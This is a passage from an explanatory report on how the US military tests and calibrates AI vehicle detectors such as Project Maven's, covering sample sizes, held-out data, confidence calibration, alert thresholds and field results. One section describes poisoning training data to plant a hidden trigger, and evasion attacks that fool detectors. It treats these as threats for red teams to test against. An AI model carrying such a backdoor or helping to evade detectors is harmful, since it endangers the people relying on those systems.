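Version B has the better average but can no longer find vehicles under netting. If an enemy keeps 60% of its trucks under netting and the rest in the open on clear days, version A will find about 51% of them (0.6 × 20% + 0.4 × 97%) and version B will find 40%. Anyone with the figures for each condition can repeat this calculation for the mix of conditions they expect, but someone with only the averages would probably choose B.

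Training can also favour B, because the training program reduces total error and netted vehicles contribute little to it. The Department of Defense guidebook therefore advises testers to find out which measure the programmers optimised, and to plan tests that distinguish average from worst-case performance. It also warns against scores that merge precision and recall into one number. The most common, F1, gives both equal weight, but for most missions a missed launcher and a false alarm have very different consequences.

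### How many trials are enough

Version A found 10 of the 50 vehicles under netting. This 20% result is compatible with a true recall of about 10% to 34%.

Even a perfect result leaves room for doubt. Suppose a detector finds all 300 trucks in a test. If its true miss rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of no misses in n trials is (1 − p)^n. By the usual 95% convention, the tester rules out any miss rate that would produce such a clean result less than 5% of the time. The highest rate left is

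p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

If a detector misses no trucks in 300 trials, the 95% upper confidence limit on its miss rate is about 1%. A detector that misses one truck in a hundred would pass this test without a miss about 5% of the time. With no misses in 30 trials, the limit is 9.5%, and lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000 such trials. One miss in 300 trials raises the limit to about 1.6%.

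A trial is one truck passing through the camera's view, and the tester has to decide beforehand what counts as finding it. If one correct box around the truck in ten seconds of video is enough, a detector can pass while showing the operator almost nothing. The trials also have to cover the variety of trucks and conditions found in use, because driving one truck past the same camera 300 times mostly tests the detector on that truck.

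### Why 9,000 frames can be worth 60

Counting frames can overstate the size of a video test. Thirty ten-second clips of 300 frames each contain 9,000 frames, but if the detector misses a truck in one frame, it will probably miss it in the next. The within-clip correlation, ρ, measures how strongly the results within a clip are related. It is 0 if the result in one frame gives no information about the others in the clip, and 1 if all frames in a clip have the same result.

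Score each frame 1 for a miss and 0 for a hit, and let σ² be the variance of one score. For a clip of m frames, the variance of the total is mσ² from the individual frames plus ρσ² for each of the m(m − 1) ordered pairs, which comes to mσ²[1 + (m − 1)ρ]. If different clips are independent, the average over all n frames in the test has variance

σ²[1 + (m − 1)ρ] / n

The average of N independent frames has variance σ²/N. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent frames that would carry as much information:

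N = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

With n = 9,000, m = 300 and ρ = 0.5, N is 9,000/150.5, or about 60. If the detector finds the truck in 90% of the frames, the margin of error is nearly 8 percentage points either way, compared with 0.6 points if the frames are treated as independent.

The formula also shows how to spend a labelling budget. With the same correlation of 0.5:

| Footage | Frames to label | Worth in independent frames |
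| --- | --- | --- |
| 30 clips, 10 frames from each | 300 | 55 |
| 30 clips, 300 frames from each | 9,000 | 60 |
| 30 clips, 600 frames from each | 18,000 | 60 |
| 60 clips, 300 frames from each | 18,000 | 120 |

Labelling ten frames from each clip gives nearly as much information as labelling all 300, and doubling the length of the clips adds almost nothing. Doubling the number of clips doubles the information. (The formula assumes the same correlation between any two frames of a clip. A long clip in which the aircraft circles the truck is worth more than this, because the view changes.)

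If the detector misses nothing, the tester can't estimate ρ from the test. The cautious choice is to count each clip as one trial, in which case the miss rate could be as high as 9.5% for 30 clips. Even that limit is too low if the crew filmed all 30 clips on one afternoon at one range, because the clips share the same light, ground and probably trucks.

### Footage the programmers have not seen

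Repeated testing on the same footage also produces scores that are too high. Suppose a programmer tests 20 versions of a detector on the same 60 trucks, and each version finds 90% of trucks in the long run. If the versions' errors are independent, the best of them will typically find 58 of the 60, or 97%. The programmer keeps that version and reports its score, but in use it will still find 90% in the long run.

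The Department of Defense manual requires four sets of data. Programmers fit the model to a training set and use a validation set to adjust the model's settings. Programmers and testers share a test set. The testers also keep an independent test set to themselves, which shares no examples with the other three and contains both familiar and new kinds of image. The manual calls for the independent set to grow over time.

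Neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so testers should divide footage by flight or, better, by place. To choose the new kinds of image, testers have to know which images the programmers already used. The manual makes the programme manager responsible for giving testers access to the training data, but some contracts don't allow this. For systems in which the government can't even run the model separately from the rest of the equipment, the guidebook recommends that testers look for typical failures of learned models in the whole system.

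### Simulating bad weather and faulty cameras

Nobody can order fog for a Tuesday, so testers also degrade existing footage by computer. A simple model of haze assumes that light from the ground fades with distance and that the haze adds brightness of its own:

brightness in the image = t × true brightness + (1 − t) × haze brightness

The share of the light that gets through, t, equals e^(−βd), where d is the distance and β the density of the haze. Suppose a truck has brightness 40, the road 120 and the haze 200. When half the light gets through, the truck appears at 120 and the road at 160, so the difference between them shrinks from 80 to 40. At twice the distance, a quarter gets through and the difference is 20. The test therefore has to vary haze and distance together, because a detector that copes with each separately may fail when both are present.

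Testers can simulate a shaking mount, poor focus, electronic noise, heavy compression and dead pixels. NRTK, a toolkit for degrading images, can apply sensor-specific changes, according to Kitware's *CDAO JATIC* (2024). The tester increases the fault in steps and measures recall at each one. This shows whether performance declines gradually or drops suddenly at the edge of the tested range, a question raised in the Department of Defense guidebook. If recall falls from 0.90 to 0.85 and then to 0.79, the operator gets some warning. If it falls from 0.90 to 0.88 and then to 0.35, the picture may still look acceptable when the detector is missing most of the objects it should find.

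Simulated haze lacks the patchiness of real haze, and many cameras raise their contrast automatically in haze, which also amplifies the noise. Testers can judge how far to trust the simulation by running the model on a few clips from a day with real haze. If recall is 0.60 in real haze and 0.80 in simulated haze of the same density, the simulated test is too easy.

Some checks don't need labels, so testers can run them on large amounts of ordinary footage. In metamorphic testing, the tester changes a frame in a way that has a known effect on the right answer. If the frame is mirrored, for example, the detector's boxes should be mirrored too. In differential testing, the tester runs two detectors on the same footage and looks at where they disagree. Both methods find errors that a test on a small labelled set would miss. However, metamorphic testing won't reveal a truck that the detector misses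 in both versions of the frame, and differential testing won't reveal one that both detectors miss.

### Synthetic images

Programmers also use wholly computer-generated images, especially for vehicles they have few pictures of. A simulator can show a rare launcher from every angle in every season, with perfect labels. But a detector can learn something that is true only in the simulator. If the simulated trucks all have slightly sharper edges than the ground around them, the detector can learn to rely on that sharpness, which won't work on compressed video from a real aircraft.

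According to the guidebook, a model trained on synthetic images will work on real ones only if both contain the relationships it has learned to use, and nobody knows beforehand which those will be. The guidebook suggests comparing the two collections by principal component analysis, which finds the main ways in which the images in a collection vary. If the results differ a lot, the simulator probably has a flaw. Similar results are weaker evidence that the simulator is sound, because the detector may use a small detail that hardly affects the main patterns. A more informative test is to run the detector on real and synthetic images of the same kinds of scene and compare its scores.

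The Department of Defense manual also allows synthetic images in the independent test set. This makes sense for scenes that are too rare or dangerous to film. But if the training and test images come from the same simulator, a shortcut the model learned from the simulator's images will also raise its test score. The manual requires test plans to define which data are real and which are synthetic, and the scores for the two should also be reported separately.

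### When someone is trying to fool the detector

Ordinary tests measure how often a detector fails when nobody is trying to make it fail. Suppose it misses 1% of trucks in normal traffic, and the missed trucks have something in common, such as an unusual load. An opponent who discovers this can load every truck that way, and the detector may then miss nearly all of them. Running more random trials doesn't protect against this, because the opponent chooses the conditions.

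Armies have long used nets and dummy vehicles to deceive human observers, and these can work on detectors too. Changes too small for a person to notice can also alter a learned model's output, so a person who checks the video may see nothing odd in a frame that has fooled the detector. In data poisoning, someone tampers with the training data, and the finished model may behave normally until a particular sign appears in the picture. Tests that don't include the sign would not reveal the tampering, so records of where the training images came from can be a better defence than more test footage.

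The Department of Defense manual requires survivability tests to cover poisoning, evasion (attempts to deceive a working model) and attempts to extract information from or about the model. Testers usually give these tests to a red team, a group that plays the opponent. A successful attack shows programmers a real weakness, but a failed one doesn't prove the model is secure, because another team or more time might have produced a different result. A detailed list of weaknesses would help a real opponent, which is a plausible reason to keep results secret, but secrecy makes it hard for outsiders to judge the tests.

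### The Pentagon's frameworks and tools

The Pentagon's AI office, known until recently as the Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO), divides testing into four frameworks, outlined in its *Test and Evaluation of Evolving AI Systems* (2024). For a truck detector, the model framework covers counts like those described above. The systems integration framework covers how the detector works inside the ground station, for instance whether boxes appear promptly and on the right frame. The human-systems integration framework covers whether the operator makes better decisions with the boxes than without them. The operational framework covers how the crew and the detector perform on a realistic mission against a realistic opponent.

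A good result at one level doesn't guarantee one at the next. The research institute CNAS (2025) warns that technical measures may not correlate directly with operational performance. A detector with 95% recall is of little use if its boxes arrive ten seconds after the aircraft has turned away. Programmers often compress a model to fit a small computer on the aircraft. The compressed version can make different errors, and the manual tells testers to consider this.

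The same office funds the Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability, or JATIC. MITRE, a non-profit company that runs research centres for the US government, describes JATIC as a suite of compatible tools for testing AI models, and has run a project to try them on image classification and object detection. The suite includes NRTK and the heat-map package xaitk-saliency. According to Kitware, which builds both, Pentagon programmes had been writing their own test tools, with little assurance that the tools were mature or would work together. Kitware received $2.2 million for a second, one-year phase of the work. Shared tools make results easier to compare, but each tester still needs suitable footage.

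In 2026 the government also asked companies for new ways to evaluate AI, in an effort called Mystic Depot. DefenseScoop reported that agencies wanted benchmarks, a system for running them on classified networks and a way to simulate difficult conditions. According to ExecutiveGov, the system should also measure whether people and machines do better together than either does alone. Companies had until 24 March to respond.

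### AGAIM and the model card

NGA, the mapping and imagery agency that supplies many of Maven's detectors, has its own scheme, the Accreditation of GEOINT (geospatial intelligence) AI Models, or AGAIM. When NGA announced the pilot in September 2024, it said that accreditation evaluates the method and robustness of a programme's model development and test procedures (NGA, 2024). That describes a review of how a team builds and tests its model. The announcement doesn't make clear whether NGA also tests the model on secret footage of its own.

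The agency's director at the time, Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, linked the scheme to positive identification, the requirement to establish what a target is before attacking it. In DefenseScoop's *NGA launches new pilot program to standardize computer vision model accreditation*, Whitworth said that having good models affects whether the United States has to apologise for a mistake. Whitworth (2025) announced in *VADM Whitworth Delivers Keynote at 2025 GEOINT Symposium* that by May 2025 the agency had set criteria for its model card and accredited two models. NGA Maven used one, and another intelligence agency had developed the other. Neither the criteria nor a later count appears to be public.

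A model card is a short document that comes with a trained model and describes its intended use, how it was tested and how it scored in various conditions. A data card describes the images, including where they came from and who labelled them. A useful model card for a truck detector would state that the detector found 679 of 700 vehicles on clear days and 10 of 50 under netting, how many separate flights these came from, and that nobody tested it over snow. An operator could act on that without knowing anything about the network. A card that gave only the overall recall of 91.9% would be accurate but almost useless, because it would not show that the detector missed most vehicles under netting.

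In spring 2026 NGA opened the scheme to more companies. SpaceNews' *NGA pushes AI adoption as demand grows for always-on intelligence* describes a 90-day process for validating their computer vision models, and reports that accredited models could give companies an advantage in competing for contracts. The campaign ran until 21 July, according to SpaceWatch.Global's *GEOINT 2026* (2026). Its results do not seem to be public.

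Ninety days is quick for a government approval, but models can change faster than that. In the speech that announced the first accreditations, Whitworth also described GAMBLER, a system that lets units in the field train a new detector in hours or days instead of months. The Department of Defense guidebook warns that every retraining changes a model's performance, and that people generally can't predict how much. An accreditation therefore gives limited assurance about a version that a unit has since retrained. A sensible minimum is to run the new version on the old version's independent test clips and compare the results condition by condition, which would reveal the loss of the netted vehicles in the example above.

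### Fewer people to oversee the tests

While the written guidance has grown, the Pentagon has cut the staff of the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), which oversees operational tests of major weapons. The armed services run most of these tests themselves, and DOT&E reviews whether they are adequate. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office reduced to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader (Military Times, *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader*, 2025). The Pentagon's spokesman, quoted by DefenseScoop, said the decision would remove redundancy and place more trust in the services and commands.

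*Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, examines the effects of staff cuts at the Pentagon's operational testing office. The civilian posts in its table add up to 89 in May 2025, 30 in June and 45 in January 2026. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) gives a different starting figure of 126 posts, 106 of them filled. The number of programmes the testing office oversees fell from 265 in 2024 to 173 in 2025, partly because of cancellations and mergers.

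Staff told GAO that they now had more programmes to cover, some in fields they didn't know, and that this raised the risk of weapons reaching troops with undocumented shortcomings. They also worried that the services could use a faster purchasing route to avoid some tests. The order ended work at the Institute for Defense Analyses, which had supported the office, and CBS News reported that the institute's president expected to lose staff. GAO found that the stoppage disrupted access to test data for about two months. These are mostly the views of people whose office had shrunk, and GAO's findings concern weapons in general. But testing a detector properly takes specialists, so losing expertise probably does more harm there than one would expect from the number of posts cut.

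The manual that describes the independent test set came out in December 2024, before the cuts. It covers detectors trained on labelled images but excludes generative AI, so it does not apply to models that describe video in words. The Department of Defense (2025) added a guidebook for testing autonomous systems in September 2025.

### Can testing replace understanding?

In principle, testing can show how often a detector makes mistakes even if nobody understands how it works. Doctors likewise prescribed aspirin for about seventy years because experience showed that it relieved pain, before anyone worked out how. If a tester could draw clips at random from all the footage on which a detector will ever run, the measured error rate would match the rate in use, within the margin of error, whatever the detector relied on. The measured rate would also reflect conditions that nobody had thought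 of, because they would appear in the sample about as often as in use.

A random sample of footage can include conditions that nobody thought to test, but it has two weaknesses. First, it often misses rare conditions. If a condition occurs in one clip in a thousand, a random sample of 300 clips has a 74% chance of containing no example of it. Second, nobody can sample footage from a war that hasn't started, against an opponent who will react to the detector. A designed test solves the first problem by filming many examples of a rare condition, such as trucks under camouflage netting, but it covers only the conditions someone thought of.

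The Department of Defense guidebook says that a model can do well on a small number of test cases by "getting lucky", and that people who depend on it need assurance that it is making decisions for the right reasons. Heat maps and feature lists can't yet give that assurance reliably, but they can suggest what to film for a test, such as cars from directly overhead. Following a wrong suggestion wastes a flight, but if a programmer skips the flight because of a reassuring explanation that is wrong, the people using the detector in combat may be the first to discover the mistake.

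Some of the remaining risks are easy to detect. The aircraft records its height, camera angle, sensor and position, so software can compare each flight with the conditions on the model card and warn the operator when nobody has tested the detector at that height or in that region. It can't warn the operator about a new kind of netting, because those records don't show whether netting is present.

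## Interpreting confidence scores and setting the alert threshold

An operator who sees "truck 0.83" may think there is an 83% chance that a truck is there. The detector calculates this score in its last step, without checking how often detections with similar scores have been right. Somebody has to measure that separately, on footage like the operator's.

### From raw scores to confidence

For each box, the network's last layer produces a raw score for every name on the list, which can be any number, positive or negative. Many detectors convert each raw score z on its own:

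confidence = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A raw score of 0 becomes 0.50, 1.6 becomes 0.83 and 4 becomes 0.98. Other models use a formula called softmax, in which the names compete:

confidence in name k = e^(z_k) / Σ e^(z_j)

Softmax converts raw scores of 4 for truck, 2 for car and 1 for bus into confidences of 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. Apart from rounding, the confidences always add up to 1. If the video shows a combine harvester, softmax therefore still divides all the confidence among truck, car and bus, unless the programmers have included a category for everything else.

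Training tends to push the scores too high. The usual penalty is the negative logarithm of the confidence in the right answer, which is 0.105 at a confidence of 0.90 and 0.010 at 0.99. Once a network labels nearly all its training images correctly, the training program can still reduce the penalty by moving the scores closer to 1. On new images the network makes more mistakes, but its scores stay high. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) found in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* that the average confidence of a 110-layer network was well above its accuracy, while an older five-layer design was less accurate but had confidence closer to its accuracy. *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts* (2025) gives an example closer to military use, in which a network's scores for whether an image contained a vehicle were too close to 0 and 1.

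### Right 25% of the time, 90% confident

Major General Daniel Simpson, then a senior Air Force intelligence official, described the best-known military case of a program's misplaced confidence in Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* (December 2021). The Air Force was testing an experimental target-recognition program, first with data from a sensor looking for a single surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle, then with data from a second sensor looking for several missiles from almost directly overhead. Simpson said that the program was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time", although its confidence implied a 90% success rate. He blamed the training data, not the algorithm.

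The new viewing angle is a plausible cause of this failure and the one people usually cite, but the sensor and the number of missiles also changed, and Simpson did not separate their effects. It is also unclear whether the 25% was the share of detections that were correct or the share of missiles that the program found, and whether the 90% was an average score. The only evidence for the case is a general's spoken summary of a system that the Air Force has not identified.

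Little more seems to have been published since the 2021 account. In 2026 Katie Livingstone repeated the two figures in Air Force Times and wrote that the program had scored 25% in "real conditions", although the 2021 account describes only a test. Her article also cites Pentagon data, published by Bloomberg in 2024, in which Maven correctly identified objects about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, and less than 30% of the time in conditions such as bad weather. The article doesn't give Maven's confidence scores, so a reader can't tell whether they fell along with its accuracy.

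### Calibration

A detector is calibrated if 80% of its boxes with a score of 0.8 are right, 90% of those with a score of 0.9, and so on. To measure this, a tester sorts the boxes into ranges by score and compares the average score in each range with the share of boxes that were right. Expected calibration error, or ECE, is the average gap, weighted by the number of boxes:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |share right in range b − average score in range b|

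Here n_b is the number of boxes in range b and N is the total. For a made-up test with 1,000 boxes:

| Score range | Boxes | Average score | Share right | Gap | Contribution to ECE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2–0.4 | 300 | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.06 | 0.018 |
| 0.4–0.6 | 200 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.020 |
| 0.6–0.8 | 200 | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.15 | 0.030 |
| 0.8–1.0 | 300 | 0.92 | 0.70 | 0.22 | 0.066 |
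| All | 1,000 | 0.61 | 0.47 | | 0.134 |

The expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.134, but for an operator who looks only at high-scoring boxes, the gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.22. If Simpson's two figures were averages over the same detections, that program's ECE was at least 0.65.

A low ECE can also mislead. Suppose that among boxes with a score of 0.9, all of those from clear days are right but only 80% of those from dusk are. With equal numbers of each, 90% are right overall and the gap is zero, although the score is too low for clear days and too high for dusk. A detector that gave every box in the table a score of 0.472 would also have an ECE of zero, because 472 of the 1,000 are right, but its scores would be useless for choosing which boxes to check first. The calculation also leaves out objects that the detector missed.

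The result also depends on what counts as a correct box. Testers usually require an overlap of at least 0.5 with the real object, using the same measure as trackers. If a box is the correct size but two pixels too far right and one too low, the overlap is 0.87 for an object of 32 by 96 pixels and only 0.30 for one of 4 by 12. Zhang and Su (2026), in *Correctness Metric Matters*, studied this problem in infrared drone images of people. Of the detections that failed the 0.5 rule and had no other person nearby to confuse the matching, 83.8% passed a measure based on the distance between the boxes. An operator would probably have found the person in most of these cases. Training the detector to match its scores to the overlap rule made its calibration worse.

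### Correcting the scores

One simple correction replaces each score with the share of boxes in its range that were right, so a box scored 0.92 in the table would show 0.70. Another, temperature scaling, divides all the raw scores by the same number T before the softmax step. With T = 2, the raw scores of 4, 2 and 1 become 2, 1 and 0.5, and the confidence in "truck" falls from 0.84 to 0.63. The order of the names stays the same, so the model still labels the object a truck. The programmer picks the T that gives the lowest penalty on labelled images left out of training. For the 110-layer network, temperature scaling reduced the ECE from 16.53% to 1.26%.

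This works only if the images used to choose T resemble those the model later processes. In *On Calibration of Object Detectors*, Kuzucu, Oksuz and colleagues (2024) tested a more flexible correction, which uses a rising step curve to convert old scores to new ones. Without correction, a detector of everyday objects had a calibration error of 12.8 points. Fitting the curve to separate images from the same collection as the test images reduced the error to 1.3, but fitting it to a different collection increased the error to 14.2.

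They also fitted the curve to familiar images and then changed the test images. These results use a stricter measure, which compares the scores with how closely the boxes fit:

| Test images | Error without correction | Error with correction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Same collection | 12.7 | 7.7 |
| Same collection, artificially degraded | 14.6 | 10.7 |
| Different collection | 16.4 | 17.2 |

The correction still helped when the familiar scenes were degraded, but not when the scenes came from elsewhere. It might therefore not help a military unit that moves to a new region.

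Confidence scores can be even harder to interpret for overhead images. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) tested 16 image networks on four collections of overhead images and added simulated cloud at five levels. Average accuracy fell from 0.84 on clean images to 0.34 at the middle level and 0.15 at the highest, and almost all the networks became overconfident. Among those pretrained on satellite or aerial images, temperature scaling barely changed the expected calibration error (ECE) at the middle level, which was 0.400 without it and 0.403 with it. Leaving out the least confident tenth of the answers improved accuracy on clean images, but the benefit disappeared as the cloud thickened. An operator who double-checks only low-scoring boxes could therefore miss many of the errors.

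These networks classified whole images rather than finding objects in them, and motion blur did much less damage than cloud. But the pattern matches Simpson's account, and here the methods and numbers are published. A new correction would need labelled images from the new conditions. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), a survey of detectors moved between settings, describes recalibration without such labels as difficult.

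### Flagging unfamiliar objects

*Hands on the Trigger* (2026), from Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that a targeting algorithm moved to a new environment will give confident but wrong outputs, and that neither operators nor current systems can be relied on to notice. "Will" is too strong, because how much performance suffers depends on the kind of change, but automatic warnings do have serious gaps.

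The simplest warning flags a box when even the detector's best score for it is low. This assumes that unfamiliar objects get low scores, and they often don't. Another warning uses the values inside the network. The programmer stores these values for many training objects, and the software flags a new box if its values are far from all of them. This assumes that objects that look unfamiliar to a person also produce unusual internal values. In the cloud tests, networks pretrained on satellite and aerial images were more overconfident than the other networks, but their internal values changed less. Lehmann and colleagues still consider internal values a more promising signal than the score.

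Both kinds of warning usually work only if the detector has drawn a box around the object. Montoya, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2025), in *FindMeIfYouCan*, tested them with several detectors on photographs containing objects from outside the training list. When these objects resembled ones on the list, as a fox resembles a dog, the methods correctly identified about 14% of them as unknown. For the least similar objects the figure was 3–9%, depending on the method. The detectors in the test with the least similar objects had also trained on different images, so similarity may not be the only reason for the gap. The detectors drew no box around most of the unknown objects. They found similar objects more often, but also more often labelled them as something on the list.

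If this carries over to drone video, the detector might label a new launcher built on a truck chassis "truck", and might draw no box around one with an unusual shape, leaving nothing to attach a warning to. Setting the cutoff so that 95% of familiar detections pass, as Montoya and colleagues did, would also produce about 50 unnecessary warnings per 1,000 familiar boxes.

Other tools check whether the images as a whole have changed. Almansour and Tonguz (2026), in *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models*, compared three free ones on drone and satellite-style imagery and found trade-offs between how well and how quickly they detected a change. An operator who is warned that the terrain looks unfamiliar has reason to distrust the scores, but can't tell from the warning which boxes are wrong.

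### Thresholds with a guarantee

Conformal prediction uses labelled images to set limits on a model's errors. Andéol, Mossina and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control*, apply it to the detector's threshold. The programmer first chooses α, the largest acceptable average share of missed objects. Using n labelled images, a program then works out R, the average share missed per image, for each possible threshold. It picks the highest threshold for which

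(n × R + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

The added 1 covers the case where the detector misses everything in the next image. With 99 images and a limit of 10%, R can be at most 9/99, or about 9.1%. With fewer than nine images, no threshold meets the limit.

The same approach can add a margin around each box and replace a single name with a set of possible names. An operator who sees "truck or launcher" instead of "truck" knows to look again. The sets can become too large to be useful, and *Probabilistic Object Detection with Conformal Prediction* (2026) notes that larger sets also lead to wider margins around the boxes.

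The guarantee holds for any detector, even a badly calibrated one, provided the labelled and new images are independent draws from the same source. Frames from the same video clip are not independent, so the programmer should count clips rather than frames. The limit also applies only on average, so a detector can meet it while missing almost every vehicle under netting.

Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026), in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, tested how a detector's threshold performs when the images change. They set the threshold on clear daytime road images so that the detector would miss at most 20% of objects. At night it missed 28–36%. New thresholds set on night images brought the misses back within the limit but produced 43–117 false alarms per image, which few people could work with. Separate thresholds also require the system to identify the current conditions, and the researchers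 could not get it to recognise fog from the camera image alone.

### Twenty launchers among 10,000 vehicles

Even without any change in the images, most alerts can be wrong if the target is rare. Suppose that 10,000 vehicles pass under a drone and 20 of them are missile launchers. An operator can choose between two thresholds:

| | Low threshold | High threshold |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Launchers found | 18 of 20 | 12 of 20 |
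| False alarms | 200 of 9,980 other vehicles | 10 of 9,980 other vehicles |
| Alerts that are right | 18 of 218 (8%) | 12 of 22 (55%) |
| Launchers missed | 2 | 8 |
| Time to check the alerts, at 30 seconds each | 109 minutes | 11 minutes |

At the low threshold, the detector finds 90% of the launchers and raises a false alarm for only 2% of other vehicles. But there are 499 other vehicles for each launcher, so the false alarms outnumber the launchers found by 11 to 1. If 200 of the 10,000 vehicles were launchers, the same detector at the same threshold would find 180 and raise about 196 false alarms, so 48% of its alerts would be right.

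A score can become misleading for the same reason. Suppose a programmer calibrates a detector on a collection in which half the vehicles are launchers, and nine out of ten vehicles that score 0.9 are launchers. In the traffic above, there are 499 other vehicles for each launcher, so the odds that a vehicle with that score is a launcher fall from 9:1 to 9:499. A score of 0.9 now means a 1.8% chance of a launcher, even if launchers and other vehicles look the same as they did in the collection. Test collections often contain far more targets than ordinary traffic, so an operator needs to know what mix of vehicles the calibration assumed.

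### Maven's adjustable setting

In 2018 Lieutenant Colonel Garry Floyd, then deputy chief of Project Maven, described a "slide rule" for confidence. According to the defence news site C4ISRNET, some operators might want to see only detections with a confidence of 80% or higher, while others might go down to 20% to get hits that a person wouldn't normally see. Floyd said the software had already, a couple of times in the field, picked up things the human eye missed.

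The best setting depends on how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm. Taylor and colleagues use λ for the number of false alarms a user would accept to avoid one miss. If a box has probability p of being real, hiding it has an expected cost of λp, and showing it has an expected cost of 1 − p. The software should therefore show the box when

p ≥ 1 / (1 + λ)

Floyd's 20% setting suits someone who would accept four false alarms to avoid one miss, and the 80% setting suits someone who considers a false alarm four times as bad as a miss. This reasoning holds only if the percentages are calibrated, and Floyd did not say whether Maven's were.

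An analyst searching hours of video for launchers has a cueing task, in which the software only suggests where to look. A false alarm takes perhaps 30 seconds to check, but the analyst may never look at a launcher the software misses. In the example, the low threshold finds six more launchers than the high one and raises 190 more false alarms, or about 32 for each extra launcher. That may well be worthwhile, because checking all 10,000 vehicles at 30 seconds each would take 83 hours.

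In a targeting task, the detection becomes part of the case for attacking a particular vehicle. A higher threshold is appropriate because a false alarm could lead to the deaths of the people inside, especially since operators tend to accept alerts too easily. But in the example, 10 of the 22 alerts at the high threshold are still wrong. The operator needs other evidence for each alert, and can't treat the area as clear of launchers just because no more alerts appear.

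Raising the alert threshold also gives little protection if the scores are wrong. Suppose the Air Force program's detections had an average score of 0.9, but only 25% of them were right. At least half of the detections must then have scored 0.8 or higher, and with the threshold set at 0.8, at least half of the detections that passed would have been wrong.

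## Checking a model once it is in the field

Project Maven's first models reached users in December 2017 at Baledogle, an airbase in Somalia where US special forces worked. Most of what outsiders know about how well the models worked comes from *Project Maven* (2026), a book by the Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson, and from interviews about it. In a review of the book, *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, Kraus (2026) reports that the special operators found the software useless and disconnected it. A contractor later helped them get some use out of it, but more than half of its detections were still wrong.

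Manson told Hendrix (2026), in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, that the analysts gave up partly because the labels flickered, since the software handled each frame separately. If a detector finds a man in 80% of frames and its errors are independent, then at 30 frames a second his box appears or disappears about ten times a second. The software also marked far too many things. Maven sent someone who knew drone video to work alongside the analysts, and they reconsidered details such as whether to mark a person with a box or with a blob, which could hide a weapon on the person's shoulder.

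In Texas Public Radio's *The secret campaign within the Pentagon to bring AI into combat*, Manson described early models that mistook trees for people, rocks for buildings and a cloud for a school bus. She also described a live raid in which a model marked someone hiding in the bushes whom none of the people watching had seen. On another occasion, US forces were about to strike when a farmer walked across the field. People took about 40 seconds to notice him, while the software detected him much faster.

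Another review of the book, *Point, click, destroy* (2026), tells the farmer's story slightly differently. An analyst spotted the man, and Maven detected him in under a second when the team tested it on the same video. Here the software did not stop the strike, though it might have given an earlier warning. Neither success comes with a count of false alarms, which matters because a detector that flagged every bush would also have found the man in the bushes.

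### What the accuracy figures leave out

The best-known accuracy figures, which Bloomberg reported in 2024, are 84% for people and about 60% for Maven. According to The Kyiv Independent, the task was to identify a tank in various types of imagery, and Maven's accuracy dropped to 30% in snow. *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting* describes the task more broadly, as identifying objects in tests. Neither account gives people's accuracy on the snow images, so a reader can't tell how much of Maven's drop came from the model and how much from harder images.

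Other figures show the same dependence on place. *Point, click, destroy* reports that models' success rates fell from 70% in Afghanistan to 30% in the Philippines, where people stood in front of green jungle instead of yellow ground. Manson told The Wire China that in Ukraine the models couldn't recognise objects in snow or tell intact tanks from ones that had lost their turrets, and that detection scores fell to 10–30%. None of these accounts specifies whether the percentages are precision, recall or something else.

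No newer comparison between Maven and soldiers seems to be public. The nearest thing is a count of false alarms in *Point, click, destroy*, which reports that long after the US began using Maven to help Ukraine, the software still made ten incorrect detections for every square kilometre it assessed.

Suppose 50 tanks are spread over 400 square kilometres. If Maven finds 60% of them and makes ten false detections per square kilometre, it marks 30 tanks and 4,000 other things. Fewer than 1% of its detections are right, and checking them all at 30 seconds each takes about 34 hours. (The two rates may come from different versions and kinds of object, so this is only an illustration.)

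Maven's team reasonably argued that comparing the software's accuracy with people's was unfair, because the software can search areas no human team could cover. If analysts have time to search only a tenth of those 400 square kilometres, they will find about four of the 50 tanks even at 84% accuracy. But searching a larger area makes the number of false alarms more important, since people have to check what the software finds. The team also had no baseline for human performance at first, so it couldn't easily say whether a model was better or worse than the analysts it was meant to help.

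### Why errors are hard to count

The 18th Airborne Corps, the Army unit that did most to develop Maven Smart System, checks its models every 90 days. In AFCEA's *18th Airborne Corps' 'Tricky' AI Journey*, Brigadier General John Cogbill described people standing over analysts as the software labels something a tank and the analyst confirms it. The corps compares each round of checks with a baseline it has kept since 2020. Cogbill said the results had improved every time, but he gave the system a "C".

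As described, this check covers only the objects the software has marked, so it measures precision but not recall. It also uses the analyst's judgement as the standard, and an analyst looking at the same blurred image as the model may make the same mistake.

Somebody would have to visit the place to settle the matter, and that is often impossible in a war. The vehicle drives away, or a missile destroys it. Sometimes the video is gone too. When Maven's team wanted data for a model to find submarines, they found that the Navy's P-8 patrol aircraft wiped their hard drives after each mission. Even a visit may not settle the matter. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) describes how the military rejected a survivor's claim of harm after a 2019 strike on a vehicle that Maven had detected near the Syrian village of Barisha.

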